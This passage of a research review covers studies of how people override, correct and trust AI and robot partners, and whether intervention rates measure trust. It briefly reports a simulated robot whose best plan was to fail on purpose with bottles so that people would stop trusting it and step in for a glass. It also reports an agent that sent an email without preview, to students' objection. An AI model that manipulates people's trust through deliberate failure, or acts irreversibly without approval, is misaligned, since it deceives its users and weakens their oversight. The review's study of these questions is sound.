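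The evidence that the improving and worsening partners differed on these trials is indirect, because the paper doesn't report a test comparing them. The improving partner differed significantly from the reliable one, and the paper doesn't report that the worsening partner did, but this doesn't establish that the improving and worsening partners differed from each other.

Even if they did differ, people may not have given early trials extra weight. A player might simply judge the partner by its average success over all trials so far. The table below gives approximate success rates calculated from the study's settings. It assumes a paddle reach of 12.5 degrees and a spread that changes in equal steps, and it leaves out the planted errors.

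| Block | Improving partner: success in this block | Improving partner: average so far | Worsening partner: success in this block | Worsening partner: average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 21% | 79% | 79% |
| 2 | 23% | 22% | 58% | 69% |
| 3 | 26% | 23% | 45% | 61% |
| 4 | 31% | 25% | 37% | 55% |
| 5 | 37% | 27% | 31% | 50% |
| 6 | 45% | 30% | 26% | 46% |
| 7 | 58% | 34% | 23% | 43% |
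| 8 | 79% | 40% | 21% | 40% |

Both partners finish with an average of 40%, but for most of the session the player rates the worsening partner much higher. The player's estimate, averaged over the eight blocks, is 55% for the worsening partner and 28% for the improving one. Each block has one planted-error trial, so this player would defer more to the worsening partner on those trials. Early trials influence the results more because they are part of every later average.

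The asymmetry therefore suggests that players didn't closely follow the partner's current accuracy, since that would have produced similar results for both partners. It doesn't show whether they weighted all trials equally or gave early trials more weight. The final block would be a better test, because people who weight all trials equally should treat the two partners alike by then. They should defer more to the worsening partner if early trials count for more, and to the improving partner if recent trials do. However, the paper reports planted-error results only as averages over the session, and the comparison would be noisy because each person had one planted-error trial in the final block.

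Under the table's assumptions, the improving partner was right more than half the time only in the last two blocks, and the worsening partner only in the first two. Players with the improving partner had to rely mostly on their own predictions for about 72 trials before its suggestions became useful. By then, many could probably predict the landing point well without help.

Other research conflicts on what to expect. eLife's *Reliable sources* describes a study in which people judged human advisers more by past experience and inanimate objects more by recent experience. They also changed their opinions of human advisers less when new evidence contradicted those opinions. If players treated their AI partner like a person, they would have been slow to revise their first impression. But *Right, No Matter Why* summarizes research in which advisers gained a good reputation slowly and lost it quickly,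 after only a couple of bad suggestions. That would explain the high intervention rates with the improving partner. It would also predict high rates with the worsening partner after the first few blocks, though an average over the whole session could hide that change.

### Forecasts and trust

After the last round, players estimated how often they had intervened and how often they would intervene in another 96 rounds with the same partner. People with the worsening partner expected to intervene more than they thought they had so far (t(54) = −4.80, p < 0.001). For people with the improving partner, the two estimates didn't differ significantly (t(64) = 0.38, p = 0.71), even though the partner had become as accurate as the reliable one. The estimates also didn't differ significantly for players with the reliable or unreliable partner.

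People with the worsening partner had apparently noticed its decline, so they weren't judging it only by their first impression. People with the improving partner may have missed its improvement, or they may have noticed it but expected to keep intervening because their own skill had improved too. But players with the reliable and unreliable partners had also improved, and they didn't expect to intervene more, which weakens the second explanation. The forecasts fit the idea that people notice a partner's decline more readily than its progress.

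Players also rated how much they trusted the partner to catch the ball, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely". Those who expected to intervene more reported less trust, with a correlation of −0.51 (p < 0.001). Differences in trust therefore account for about 26% of the variation in expected intervention.

Brockbank and colleagues take this correlation as a sign that the forecasts reflect people's underlying trust. However, both measures are answers to the same questionnaire, and neither records what people did in the game. Some of the correlation may also come from differences between the four partners. If people with the unreliable partner gave low trust ratings and high forecasts, and people with the reliable partner did the opposite, the two answers would be correlated across the whole sample even if they were unrelated among people with the same partner. Players rated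 their trust only once, at the end, so the study can't show whether trust and intervention changed together.

### What the experiment left for later work

The analysis shows differences between groups, but not how a player's opinion of a partner changes from one trial to the next. To study that, researchers would fit competing models of learning to each person's choices and see which predicts them best. One model might update the player's estimate of the partner after every ball, while another might also let the player's own skill grow. Brockbank and colleagues recommend comparing such models and studying partners with more structured errors, such as one that aims a basketball well but throws it with the wrong force.

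*Erik Brockbank*, a list of the first author's papers updated in March 2026, includes no follow-up to the ball game study. The news page of the Cognitive Tools Lab, led by the study's senior author, Judith Fan, also has no announcement of one in entries up to August 2025.

Brockbank has since studied how people adapt to artificial opponents. In experiments published in 2024 and summarized on a Stanford profile page, Brockbank and Edward Vul had people play repeated rounds of rock, paper, scissors against bots whose moves followed fixed patterns. Players noticed and exploited simple patterns in how one move followed another but struggled with more complicated ones.

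## What makes a person change a suggestion?

Someone who gets a suggestion has to estimate the right answer, then decide whether the suggestion is far enough from that estimate to be worth changing. A simple model of these two steps describes what people would do if they knew how large their own errors and their partner's tend to be, which makes it easier to see where real people behave differently.

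### Combining two estimates

In the ball game, a player has their own idea of where the ball will land, and the partner suggests another spot. If their errors are independent and equally likely to fall on either side, the best guess is a weighted average of the two positions. Each position's weight is proportional to the inverse of its variance, which is the square of its typical error (strictly, its standard deviation):

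weight on the suggestion = (1 ÷ partner's error²) ÷ (1 ÷ partner's error² + 1 ÷ own error²)

The player's own estimate gets the rest of the weight. If the player is typically off by 15 degrees, the reliable partner, with an error of 10 degrees, gets a weight of 0.69, and the unreliable partner, with an error of 48 degrees, gets 0.09.

These weights predict how far the player will move the paddle. If the suggestion is 16 degrees off and the player's own estimate is exactly right, the predicted move is about 5 degrees (0.31 × 16) with the reliable partner and about 15 degrees (0.91 × 16) with the unreliable one.

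Brockbank and colleagues found a much smaller gap. When players intervened on planted-error trials, they moved the paddle close to 16 degrees with the unreliable partner and apparently at least 12 with the reliable one. Even if players accepted 30% of the reliable partner's planted errors, and these counted as moves of zero, the average would still be at least 8.4 degrees, well above 5.

Players seem to have given the reliable partner less weight than it deserved. Their movements could also be explained if they were more accurate than the model assumes. With a typical error of 5 degrees, they should have moved the paddle about 13 degrees with the reliable partner and 16 with the unreliable one, close to what they did. This explanation is less likely, because players that accurate would have caught nearly every ball, and they caught only 83% even in the last block.

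People did the same in a more direct test. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, had 89 people estimate the proportions of orange and blue in a display. Participants then saw a machine's estimate, revised their own and learned the right answer. The machine was accurate at first, then inaccurate, then accurate again. The table compares the weight people gave the machine's advice with the weight the formula gives, using average errors in percentage points in place of standard deviations.

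| Phase | Own average error | Machine's average error | Weight from the formula | Weight people gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3.06 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| Inaccurate | 2.91 | 5.00 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Accurate again | 2.75 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.46 |

People changed their weights in the right direction, but not nearly enough. In the first phase, their revised answers were off by 1.58 points on average, twice the error they would have made by copying the machine.

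Love and colleagues also checked whether people treated surprising advice differently, either by doubting the machine or by doubting themselves. A plain weighted average best described 77 of the 89 participants in at least one of the two accurate phases but only 36 in both, which means many didn't have a fixed strategy.

People can weigh a partner's suggestions only by how accurate they believe the partner is. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants saw an AI's recommendation while judging the probability that people in photographs were over 21. They gave the AI about 0.03 less weight for every 10 points more confidence they had in their own judgment, on a 100-point scale, and about 0.03 more weight for every 10 points more accurate they believed the AI to be. Both relationships are in the direction the model predicts, but they are weak.

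The formula also assumes that the person and the partner make independent errors. This was reasonable in the ball game, where the partner's errors were random, but it often fails when both use the same evidence. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a doctor who counts test results twice because they don't realize that an AI's diagnosis already takes them into account. Amin and colleagues show mathematically that this mistake can make a person perform worse with a weak AI adviser than alone.

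Shared errors also change the best weights. If the player's errors and the reliable partner's were correlated at 0.5, the partner's weight should rise from 0.69 to 0.86. At a correlation of 0.67, it should reach 1, because the player's own estimate would add nothing useful.

### Leaning on a robot's gaze

The formula implies that people should rely on a partner more when their own judgment is less certain. In *Predictions and goals modulate use of partner's gaze during joint action*, Perez-Osorio, Wiese and colleagues (2026) tested this with iCub, a humanoid robot. Forty-nine people sorted blue and yellow cubes. On each trial, a screen showed two bars, each a mixture of the two colors, and the participant had to place the cube on the side whose bar had more of the cube's color. Before the participant could respond, the robot turned its head and eyes toward one side.

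The robot looked toward the correct side on 80% of trials for 24 participants and on 50%, chance level, for the other 25. The bars differed by 1 or 4 percentage points on hard trials and by 5 or 8 on easy ones. The table shows how often participants chose the wrong side.

| Robot's reliability | Hard, gaze right | Hard, gaze wrong | Easy, gaze right | Easy, gaze wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16% | 31% | 3% | 4% |
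| 50% | 20% | 22% | 4% | 5% |

The robot's gaze made a detectable difference only when the robot was reliable and the trial was hard. On those trials, participants made nearly twice as many errors when the gaze was wrong. Some of those errors would have happened anyway, since people with the random robot also chose the wrong side on 22% of such trials. The error rate with the reliable robot was 9 percentage points higher, which is a rough measure of how many errors came from relying on the robot when it was wrong.

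Relying on the robot didn't help much overall, either. Weighted by how often the gaze was right, the error rate on hard trials was 19% with the reliable robot and 21% with the random one. Someone who always followed the reliable robot would have been wrong on 20% of them. So participants combined two useful sources of information but did barely better than with either alone.

A second experiment, with 39 people, tested whether a suggestion has more influence when it fits the shared goal. Participants heard a phrase such as "something to drink", then saw the robot look at one of two bottles before a letter appeared below one of them. They identified the letter faster when it appeared below the bottle the robot had looked at, but only if that bottle matched the phrase. The robot's gaze predicted the letter's position no better than chance, whether or not the bottle matched. The experiment measured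 attention, not decisions to accept or reject a suggestion, though attention may affect those decisions.

### How big a difference is worth acting on?

The second step of the model is a threshold. The player acts only if the difference between their judgment and the suggestion is large enough. Suppose the partner's error is 10 degrees, and practice reduces the player's own error from 20 degrees to 8. The typical gap between their estimates falls from √(20² + 10²), or 22.4 degrees, to √(8² + 10²), or 12.8 degrees. Whether the intervention rate rises or falls depends on the player's rule:

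| The player acts when | Rate with own error of 20 | Rate with own error of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The gap is more than 5 degrees | 82% | 70% |
| The gap is larger than the player's own error | 37% | 53% |
| The weighted average is more than 5 degrees from the suggestion | 26% | 52% |

If players change a suggestion only when it differs from their own choice by more than 5 degrees, the intervention rate falls as they improve, because a skilled player and a good partner agree more often. The rate rises if the threshold is instead the player's own error, because players then act on smaller differences as they improve.

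The last row combines both steps of the model. A beginner gives the partner a weight of 0.80, so the weighted average stays close to the suggestion even when the beginner's own estimate is far from it. A skilled player gives the partner a weight of 0.39 and ends up further from the suggestion, although the two estimates are usually closer together.

Greater skill can therefore raise or lower the intervention rate even if the partner stays the same. In the ball game, people intervened more as they improved, even with the reliable partner. This result fits the last two rules better than the first.

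Knowing the partner can also make people more patient. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, had 27 people watch a simulated robot explore tunnels. They could help it once per mission by marking a place for it to go. Novices stepped in earlier than more experienced people, who waited until closer to when the robot was actually stuck. Jiang and colleagues suggest that familiarity with robots led people to give it more time to free itself. Only five participants had substantial experience. The study measured when people helped rather than how often, but such patience would lower the intervention rate where a robot often recovers by itself.

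### Effort and stakes

Intervening takes effort, and some mistakes aren't worth it. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, include this cost in a formula for when someone will take over from a robot:

probability of intervening = Φ(value of own action − expected value of robot's action − *c*)

Here *c* depends on the effort of intervening, and Φ converts the result into a probability, so 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 84% and −1 becomes 16%. If a person's action is worth 2 units more than what they expect from the robot, they will intervene 84% of the time when *c* is 1, but only 16% of the time when *c* is 3.

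The stakes affect how much each action is worth. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's example, a robot moves quickly toward a jar at the edge of a countertop. A person is more likely to stop the robot if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, even if the robot is equally likely to hit the jar in either case. The formula uses the robot's expected action because the person has to decide before seeing what the robot does, whereas a person shown a suggestion in advance can judge the suggestion itself.

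Korkmaz and Bıyık developed the formula to train robots, including from moments when people chose not to step in. The formula is an assumption about people rather than a finding, and real people can misjudge the values. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots and tended to take over when progress stalled. Only 52% to 70% of their corrections were better than what the robot was about to do, depending on the participant or task.

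Higher stakes can also make people more careful with advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with money at stake asked for AI advice less often than participants with nothing at stake, and gave more correct answers when advice was available.

### Correcting a robot by hand

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied corrections that took physical effort. At Yale, 60 people supervised a robot arm as it placed colored shapes into holes of the same color. They could push the arm toward the right place if they thought it was going wrong. Each person watched 64 attempts. Without correction, the robot would have succeeded on 75% of attempts for half the participants and on 25% for the others. Participants believed the robot was learning from their corrections,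 but it followed preset paths.

When the competent robot's movements made its goal clear early on, people corrected it after 13.6 seconds on average, compared with 14.8 seconds for the incompetent robot. They also corrected 9.8% of the competent robot's attempts that would have succeeded, compared with 2.0% for the incompetent one. Wang and colleagues had expected people to trust the competent robot and therefore correct it later. They suggest that people held it to a higher standard and gave the incompetent robot the benefit of the doubt.

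The results for missed corrections are less clear because the paper's figures contradict each other. It reports that people failed to correct 11.3% of the incompetent robot's failures and 2.8% of the competent robot's, but also that failures made up 4.1% of the attempts people left alone with the incompetent robot. That robot was heading for failure on 48 of its 64 attempts, so missing 11.3% of those failures would mean 5.4 per person. Even if people had left all 64 attempts alone, 5.4 failures would be 8.5% of them, more than the reported 4.1%.

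The figures fit closely if the paper accidentally swapped the two measures. People would then have missed more of the competent robot's failures (7.1%) than the incompetent robot's (4.1%), as the researchers originally predicted. This would also match the ball game, where people corrected the reliable partner's planted errors less often.

Under either reading, people intervened on roughly 70% of the incompetent robot's attempts and 30% of the competent robot's. The overall intervention rate depended far more on how often the robot was about to fail than on how strict people were.

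Wang and colleagues also measured how much force people used and how precise their corrections were. Algorithms that learn from corrections often assume that people accept some imprecision to save effort. Corrections that took more effort tended to be more precise, but the correlation was weak. When the robot was incompetent, the correlation was weaker if the robot made its goal obvious than if it took an efficient path. The results on effort and timing are probably less certain than they look, because the analyses treated each person's many corrections as independent.

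### Wanting something else

A person may also change a suggestion because they want something different, even if it would have suited someone else. For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) compiled CowCorpus, a collection of 400 recorded sessions in which 20 people used an AI agent for tasks on the web. Each person did ten set tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for up to $2,000, and ten of their own choice. They could pause the agent at any time, take some steps themselves and hand back control. On average, people took 1.6 of the 8.7 steps in a set task and 0.9 of the 7.0 steps in a task they chose.

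People often intervened to correct errors, such as when the agent chose a location filter before it had finished searching for a product. They also intervened when it repeated the same useless action.

Other interventions came from preferences that people hadn't stated. Someone might ask the agent to buy toothpaste without naming a brand, then realize they wanted a particular one when they saw the agent's choice. The two-step model doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the right answer exists before the partner makes a suggestion.

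People also took over when a website was too difficult for the agent, such as one with complicated menus or a test to prove the user was human. Some feared a mistake they couldn't undo, so they stopped the agent before it had done anything wrong. This fits Korkmaz and Bıyık's formula, in which a small chance of a serious error can justify intervening.

Preferences matter in programming too. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who used coding agents and agreed to share their records. An AI model classified each session by how the user behaved. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal but corrects the agent's work in detail. A smaller group changed their goals partway through, so when they redirect the agent, it may have done exactly what they first asked.

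### Four styles of working with an agent

People with the same agent and the same tasks can still intervene very differently. Guo and colleagues measured how often each person intervened, how many steps they took, how late in the task they took them and whether they gave control back. An algorithm then sorted the participants into four groups:

| Style | How people intervened |
|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely or never |
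| Hands-on | Often and for many steps, with control passing back and forth |
| Collaborative | Selectively and earlier in the task, usually handing control back |
| Takeover | Seldom and late, usually finishing the task themselves |

Takeover and collaborative users could intervene at similar rates but leave the agent with very different amounts of work. The number of styles is less certain, because the researchers told the algorithm to sort 20 people into four groups, an average of five in each. A larger sample might show a gradual range of habits instead of distinct styles.

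### Predicting when someone will intervene

Guo and colleagues also trained AI models to predict, at each step, whether the person was about to intervene. They report that training raised the models' accuracy by 61.4–63.4 percentage points. Gemma 27B, for example, went from 23.9% correct to 85.3%. But a rule that always predicted no intervention would also have scored 85.3%, because people intervened on only about one test step in seven.

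A better measure is the F1 score, which counts both missed interventions and false alarms and is 1 for perfect predictions. Training raised Gemma's F1 score for interventions from 0.264 to 0.302. Predicting an intervention at every step would have scored 0.257, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.286 without training on these sessions. The test included only about 37 interventions, so the differences could easily be due to chance. A separate timing score, which penalizes false alarms more the earlier they come before the actual intervention, rose from 0.187 to 0.303.

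The researchers then gave the agent one of these models, so that it asked for help only when the model predicted an intervention. Users rated this version 36.8% higher on average than earlier users had rated the original. However, 12 of the 16 people who rated it had never used the original, so the change in raters may explain some of the difference.

Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, used GPT-5.6 Luna to simulate the users in 89 recorded coding sessions. Their system infers from a recording what the user wanted, what work they would accept and what prompted each request. When it wrote the user's next message in the original conversation, another AI model rated that message's similarity to the real one at 53 out of 100.

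Kim and colleagues also tested whether simulated users would object to the same things as the real ones. They told one agent to repeat actions the real user had objected to, and another to avoid them. The agent that avoided them did better in 66% of comparisons, on a score that rewarded completing the user's goals with fewer messages. If the simulated users had reacted to both agents in the same way, the figure would have been about 50%. In 52% of the sessions, the simulated users also asked for work that the real users had never requested, such as another round of checks.

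## Can a person's trust be read from how often they intervene?

Someone who rejects half of an agent's suggestions seems not to trust it much. If intervention rates were a reliable measure of trust, researchers could do without trust questionnaires, and a machine could estimate its partner's trust as they worked. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) built a robot that makes such estimates.

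### A robot that estimates trust

The robot and a person clear a table with three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass on it. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it continue or steps in and moves the object themselves. The points the team earns depend on the object:

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
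| Can | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

The robot can't observe trust, so the model represents it as a hidden state, a number from 1 to 7 that the robot has to estimate. To learn how trust changes, Chen and colleagues had 222 people do the task online with videos of the robot and rate their trust after every object. Trust rose when the robot succeeded, fell when it failed, and stayed level or dipped slightly when the person intervened.

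In the model, a person's trust determines *b*, the chance they give the robot of succeeding with a particular object. Their decision then depends on the points they expect if they let it continue:

probability of stepping in = 1 − S(*b* × points for success + (1 − *b*) × points for failure)

The function S(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) converts points into a probability, so an expected score of 0 gives 50%. Someone who gives the robot a 90% chance with the glass expects 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 9, or 1.8 points, and steps in 14% of the time. The formula gives these rates for other beliefs:

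| Believed chance of success | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 73% | 95% |
| 75% | 32% | 38% | 50% |
| 90% | 29% | 20% | 14% |

The intervention rate falls much faster for the glass than for a bottle as trust rises, so the glass is a better test of trust. Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to two possibilities, that the person believes it has a 50% chance of success with every object or that they believe it has a 90% chance. If the person lets it take the glass, the probability that they hold the more trusting belief rises from 50% to 95%. If they let it take a bottle, that probability rises only to 53%.

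The robot uses its estimate of the person's trust to plan several moves ahead. An action can earn points immediately, and it can also change that trust or reveal more about it. The robot plans with a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way to choose actions when part of the situation is hidden.

Chen and colleagues compared this robot with one that ignored changes in trust and went for the most valuable objects first. The trust-aware robot began with the bottles and left the glass until last. Both robots always succeeded. In an online experiment with 201 people, those with the trust-aware robot stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. In a laboratory experiment with a real robot and 20 people, those with the trust-aware robot stepped in 71% less often for the glass and never for the can. Teams with the trust-aware robot scored significantly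 more points in both experiments.

These results show that people intervene less on a risky object after watching the robot handle safe ones. They are weaker evidence that the robot estimated trust accurately, because a robot that always took the bottles first, without estimating trust, might have done just as well, and neither experiment tested one.

Average trust over the session also didn't differ significantly between the groups. Someone who judged trust by the number of interventions would have concluded that people trusted the trust-aware robot more. Chen and colleagues suggest that early successes raise trust more than later ones, so the other robot gained more trust whenever people let it take the glass at the start.

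Including trust in the decision model improved its fit to the original data only slightly, from a log-likelihood of −156.4 to −153.4. The trust-based version fits two numbers per object to describe people's beliefs, one more than the simpler version. A common correction subtracts one unit of log-likelihood for each extra number, which would cancel the gain.

Fewer interventions aren't always better. Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that would drop the glass 90% of the time. The best plan was for the robot to reach for the can first to test the person's trust. If the person let it continue, the robot then deliberately failed with the bottles so that the person would step in for the glass. This plan averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a plan that tried to maximize trust.

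### Steering with an imperfect adviser

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, compared how much people said they trusted an automated aid with how often they followed its advice. In the first of two experiments, 72 psychology students steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions. The aid recommended a direction, and the students had eight seconds to choose their own maneuver. They then saw how well they had done. They knew the aid was imperfect but not how often it was wrong. At the end, they rated how much they had trusted it to give accurate advice.

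The second experiment used a less reliable aid and showed half the students how confident it was in each recommendation. This made no detectable difference to trust or to compliance, which in these experiments means following the aid's advice. The table covers the 32 trials on which the ship had to turn:

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 72 | 56 |
| Aid's advice was right | 87.5% | 75% |
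| Students followed right advice | 72% | 75% |
| Students followed wrong advice | 68% | 57% |
| Correlation between trust and compliance | 0.45 | 0.59 with confidence shown, 0.67 without |

Students in the first experiment were hardly better than chance at choosing which advice to refuse. They overrode 28% of the right advice and 32% of the wrong advice, a difference that wasn't significant. Students in the second experiment did better, overriding 25% of the right advice and 43% of the wrong advice.

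In the first experiment, students did worse when they refused correct advice. The ships passed 60.7 pixels apart on average when students followed a correct recommendation to turn, and 32.1 pixels apart when they refused it. Students may have refused more often in difficult situations, which could explain some of the difference. In the second experiment, the distance differed little whether students followed or refused the advice, but those figures combine correct and incorrect advice.

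The correlation of 0.45 means differences in trust accounted for about 20% of the variation in compliance (0.45² = 0.20). Suppose a researcher picks two students at random and guesses that the one who overrode the aid less often trusted it more. If both measures follow bell curves, the guess will be right about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. At 0.67, the highest correlation in the second experiment, it will be right about 73% of the time.

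Imprecise measurement probably lowers these correlations. The trust rating was a single answer at the end of a 45-minute session. If 30% of the variation in each measure were random noise, an observed correlation of 0.45 would correspond to an underlying correlation of 0.64. Even then, trust would account for only about 40% of the variation in compliance.

Most studies have found a weaker relationship. In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) averaged the correlations from previous experiments, including an earlier report of the first ship experiment, and got 0.15. At that level, the researcher's guess would be right about 55% of the time. The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, but the highest came from only six people. The ball game's correlation of −0.51 isn't directly comparable, because it relates trust to the interventions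 players expected to make.

Trust and reliance tend to move in the same direction when a machine's reliability changes. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed experiments that varied an automated system's reliability. Greater reliability raised trust ratings about twice as fast as it raised people's reliance on the system. An intervention rate may therefore understate how much people's trust in a partner has changed.

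In the ship experiments, whether students followed a suggestion also depended on its content. Students had learned a rule that favored turning right and passing behind the other ship. In the first experiment, they followed 82% of correct advice to turn right but only 61% of correct advice to turn left. The same students used the same aid, so their general trust in it can't explain the difference.

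### Trusting oneself more

People may trust a partner and still intervene because they trust themselves more. In their 1994 paper on the simulated pasteurization plant, Lee and Moray argued that operators tend to use the automatic controllers when their trust in them exceeds their confidence in controlling the plant by hand.

Suppose two programmers rate, out of 10, their trust in a coding agent and their confidence in their own work. The first gives the agent 7 and themselves 9, and the second gives the agent 4 and themselves 2. The first programmer trusts the agent more but will probably change more of its edits. Someone who judged trust by the intervention rate alone would wrongly conclude that the second programmer trusts the agent more.

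Patton tested the explanation with more participants than the early plant studies had. In a warehouse game, about 150 students had to send off each delivery truck as soon as it was full while also matching package codes. An alert signaled when a truck was full, and it was right about 86% of the time. After practicing with and without the alert, the students chose whether to use it for the next round. They made this choice once in an easy version of the game and once in a hard one.

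Students who never chose the alert trusted it less than those who used it once or twice, but students who used it once didn't differ in trust from those who used it twice. All three groups differed from one another in self-confidence, which was highest among students who never used the alert. They also all differed in the gap between self-confidence and trust.

Students gave these ratings after the round in which they chose whether to use the alert, so the choice may have affected the ratings. For example, someone who has just managed without the alert has a reason to feel confident. The students' average self-confidence was about a point higher than their average trust, yet they used the alert more than half the time, so people don't seem to follow a strict rule of using automation only when they rate their trust in it above their self-confidence.

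People's self-confidence can differ from their skill. The students sent off trucks less accurately in the hard version (57%) than in the easy one (63%), but they were about equally confident at this task in both. A high intervention rate can therefore come from justified confidence, as in the earlier model of how skilled people should weigh suggestions, or from overconfidence.

### Wanting the final say

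A person may also want control over an action that they expect an agent to perform well. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. After each of five tasks, the students rated their trust and how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting, both on a scale from 1 to 5.

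| Task | Stakes | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | Low | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | Moderate | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | High | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email was the only task in which the agent did something that another person would see and the student couldn't undo. All 20 students objected to the agent sending it without a preview or confirmation. One acknowledged telling the agent to send the email but still thought it should have waited for a person to review it. The assignment check had higher stakes, but the agent only identified the right file and looked for missing materials, and the student could check its answer before submitting anything.

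Students also trusted the agent least with the email, so the result doesn't fully separate trust from the demand for approval. They rated its success lower there too, at 3.70 out of 5 compared with at least 4.30 on the other tasks. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the email and the assignment check differed in several ways, so the study can't show whether irreversibility or visibility mattered more. It also measured preferences rather than actual interventions.

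A demand for approval can mislead a system that infers trust from behavior. In the table-clearing model, a person steps in because they think the robot might fail. If an email agent used the same model, it might take every request for a preview as doubt about its writing. It could then complete several easy tasks to build trust, but the person would still want to preview the next email.

### Two ideas, one measure

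The students' answers illustrate a conceptual problem with using behavior to measure trust. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are different ideas that researchers measure in largely the same way. For example, researchers have used the number of times people agree with an AI's predictions as evidence of both. Benk and Sokol cite, among other studies, the income-prediction experiment in which Zhang and colleagues treated agreeing with the AI and switching to its answer as signs of trust.

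A study that uses intervention rate as its only measure of trust can't test whether the two match, because any change in intervention would count as a change in trust, whatever people think of their partner. Testing this requires a separate measure of trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* notes that some researchers call reliance "demonstrated trust", which makes reliance and trust easier to confuse.

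Benk and Sokol also point out that trusting an AI is only one way to deal with uncertainty. People also follow rules and routines, often chosen before a particular decision comes up. Someone who decides to read every outgoing email before it is sent may keep doing so even as their trust in the agent grows, in which case their behavior would mainly reflect the rule.

There are still practical reasons to infer trust from behavior. A robot can't stop after every object to give its partner a questionnaire, and people's ratings don't always predict what they do. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* treats reliance as a stand-in for trust because the two generally rise together, but notes that the strength of the relationship varies widely. Reliance can be a useful measure if researchers know what else affects it and hold those things constant.

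### Comparing people with themselves

The best reply to these objections is to look at changes in one person's intervention rate on matched suggestions. Matched suggestions are about equally good, carry similar stakes and take similar effort to change. Suppose several influences simply add up:

tendency to intervene = habit + self-confidence + stakes − effort − trust

Two people can differ in every term, so comparing their rates says little about trust. When the same person responds to matched suggestions in March and in June, their habits, the stakes and the effort should be about the same. Subtracting one from the other leaves:

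change in tendency = change in self-confidence − change in trust

If their self-confidence hasn't changed either, a higher intervention rate is good evidence that trust has fallen.

Research on the pasteurization plant suggests that following each operator over time, rather than comparing operators with each other, can make a large difference. Patton's review includes three correlations between trust and automation use from Lee and Moray's 1992 paper, all between −0.17 and −0.23. The more trusting operators used automation slightly less, if anything, though with 18 operators these correlations could easily be due to chance. But Lee's model, which was based on each operator's behavior over time, accounted for most of the variation in automation use. It also included self-confidence and individual biases, so the stronger result can't be attributed entirely to following people over time.

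*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) describes a way to separate the two kinds of comparison statistically. It splits each trust rating into the person's average and the difference from that average:

within-person trust = trust on this task − the person's average trust

Someone who rates their trust 3, 4 and 5 on three tasks has within-person values of −1, 0 and 1 (each rating minus their own average), and so does someone who rates it 1, 2 and 3. The analysis can then test whether people delegate more to the AI when they trust it more than usual, separately from whether people who are more trusting overall delegate more.

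*Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of AI financial advice, used the same kind of split and found that within-person trust was the strongest correlate of reliance (β = 0.53). As with the ball game's questionnaire, this result is weaker evidence if people only rated their own reliance.

Changes in self-confidence remain a problem, because people often get better at a task while they learn about a partner. One solution is to give the same person two partners. Suppose someone starts by changing 20% of matched suggestions from each. One partner then makes several bad mistakes, and the person later changes 50% of new matched suggestions from that partner and 30% from the other. Growing skill or fatigue could explain a 10-point rise for both partners. The additional 20-point rise for the partner that made mistakes is more likely to reflect a loss of trust in it.

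This approach needs a lot of data from each person. A researcher would need about 90 matched suggestions before the change and 90 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in intervention rate from 30% to 50% at the usual significance level. The ball game gave each player only eight planted-error trials, enough to compare groups but too few to follow one player's trust. Someone who uses a coding agent every day might respond to 90 suggestions in a week or two, but few of them would be closely matched.

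## How do intervention rates change with experience?

A person who has worked with an AI partner for months may intervene more or less often than they did at first. The simplest explanation is that the partner has changed and needs more or less correction. Researchers can rule this out by comparing matched suggestions. Four explanations then remain: the person sees the partner differently, has become better at the task, is tired, or supervises differently.

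A falling rate fits growing trust, but it also fits a tired person who has stopped reading. Better skill can push the rate up or down, as the earlier calculation for the ball game showed. Each pair of explanations needs its own test:

| Explanations to separate | Design | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| New view of the partner, better skill | Ask for an answer before each suggestion | Better skill makes these first answers more accurate |
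| New view of the partner, fatigue | Give two groups partners that change in opposite directions | Fatigue moves both groups' rates the same way on matched suggestions |
| New view of the partner, new way of supervising | Make everyone approve each suggestion throughout | A change that remains can't come from a new method |
| Better skill, fatigue | Add a long break | Fatigue fades, but most of the skill stays |
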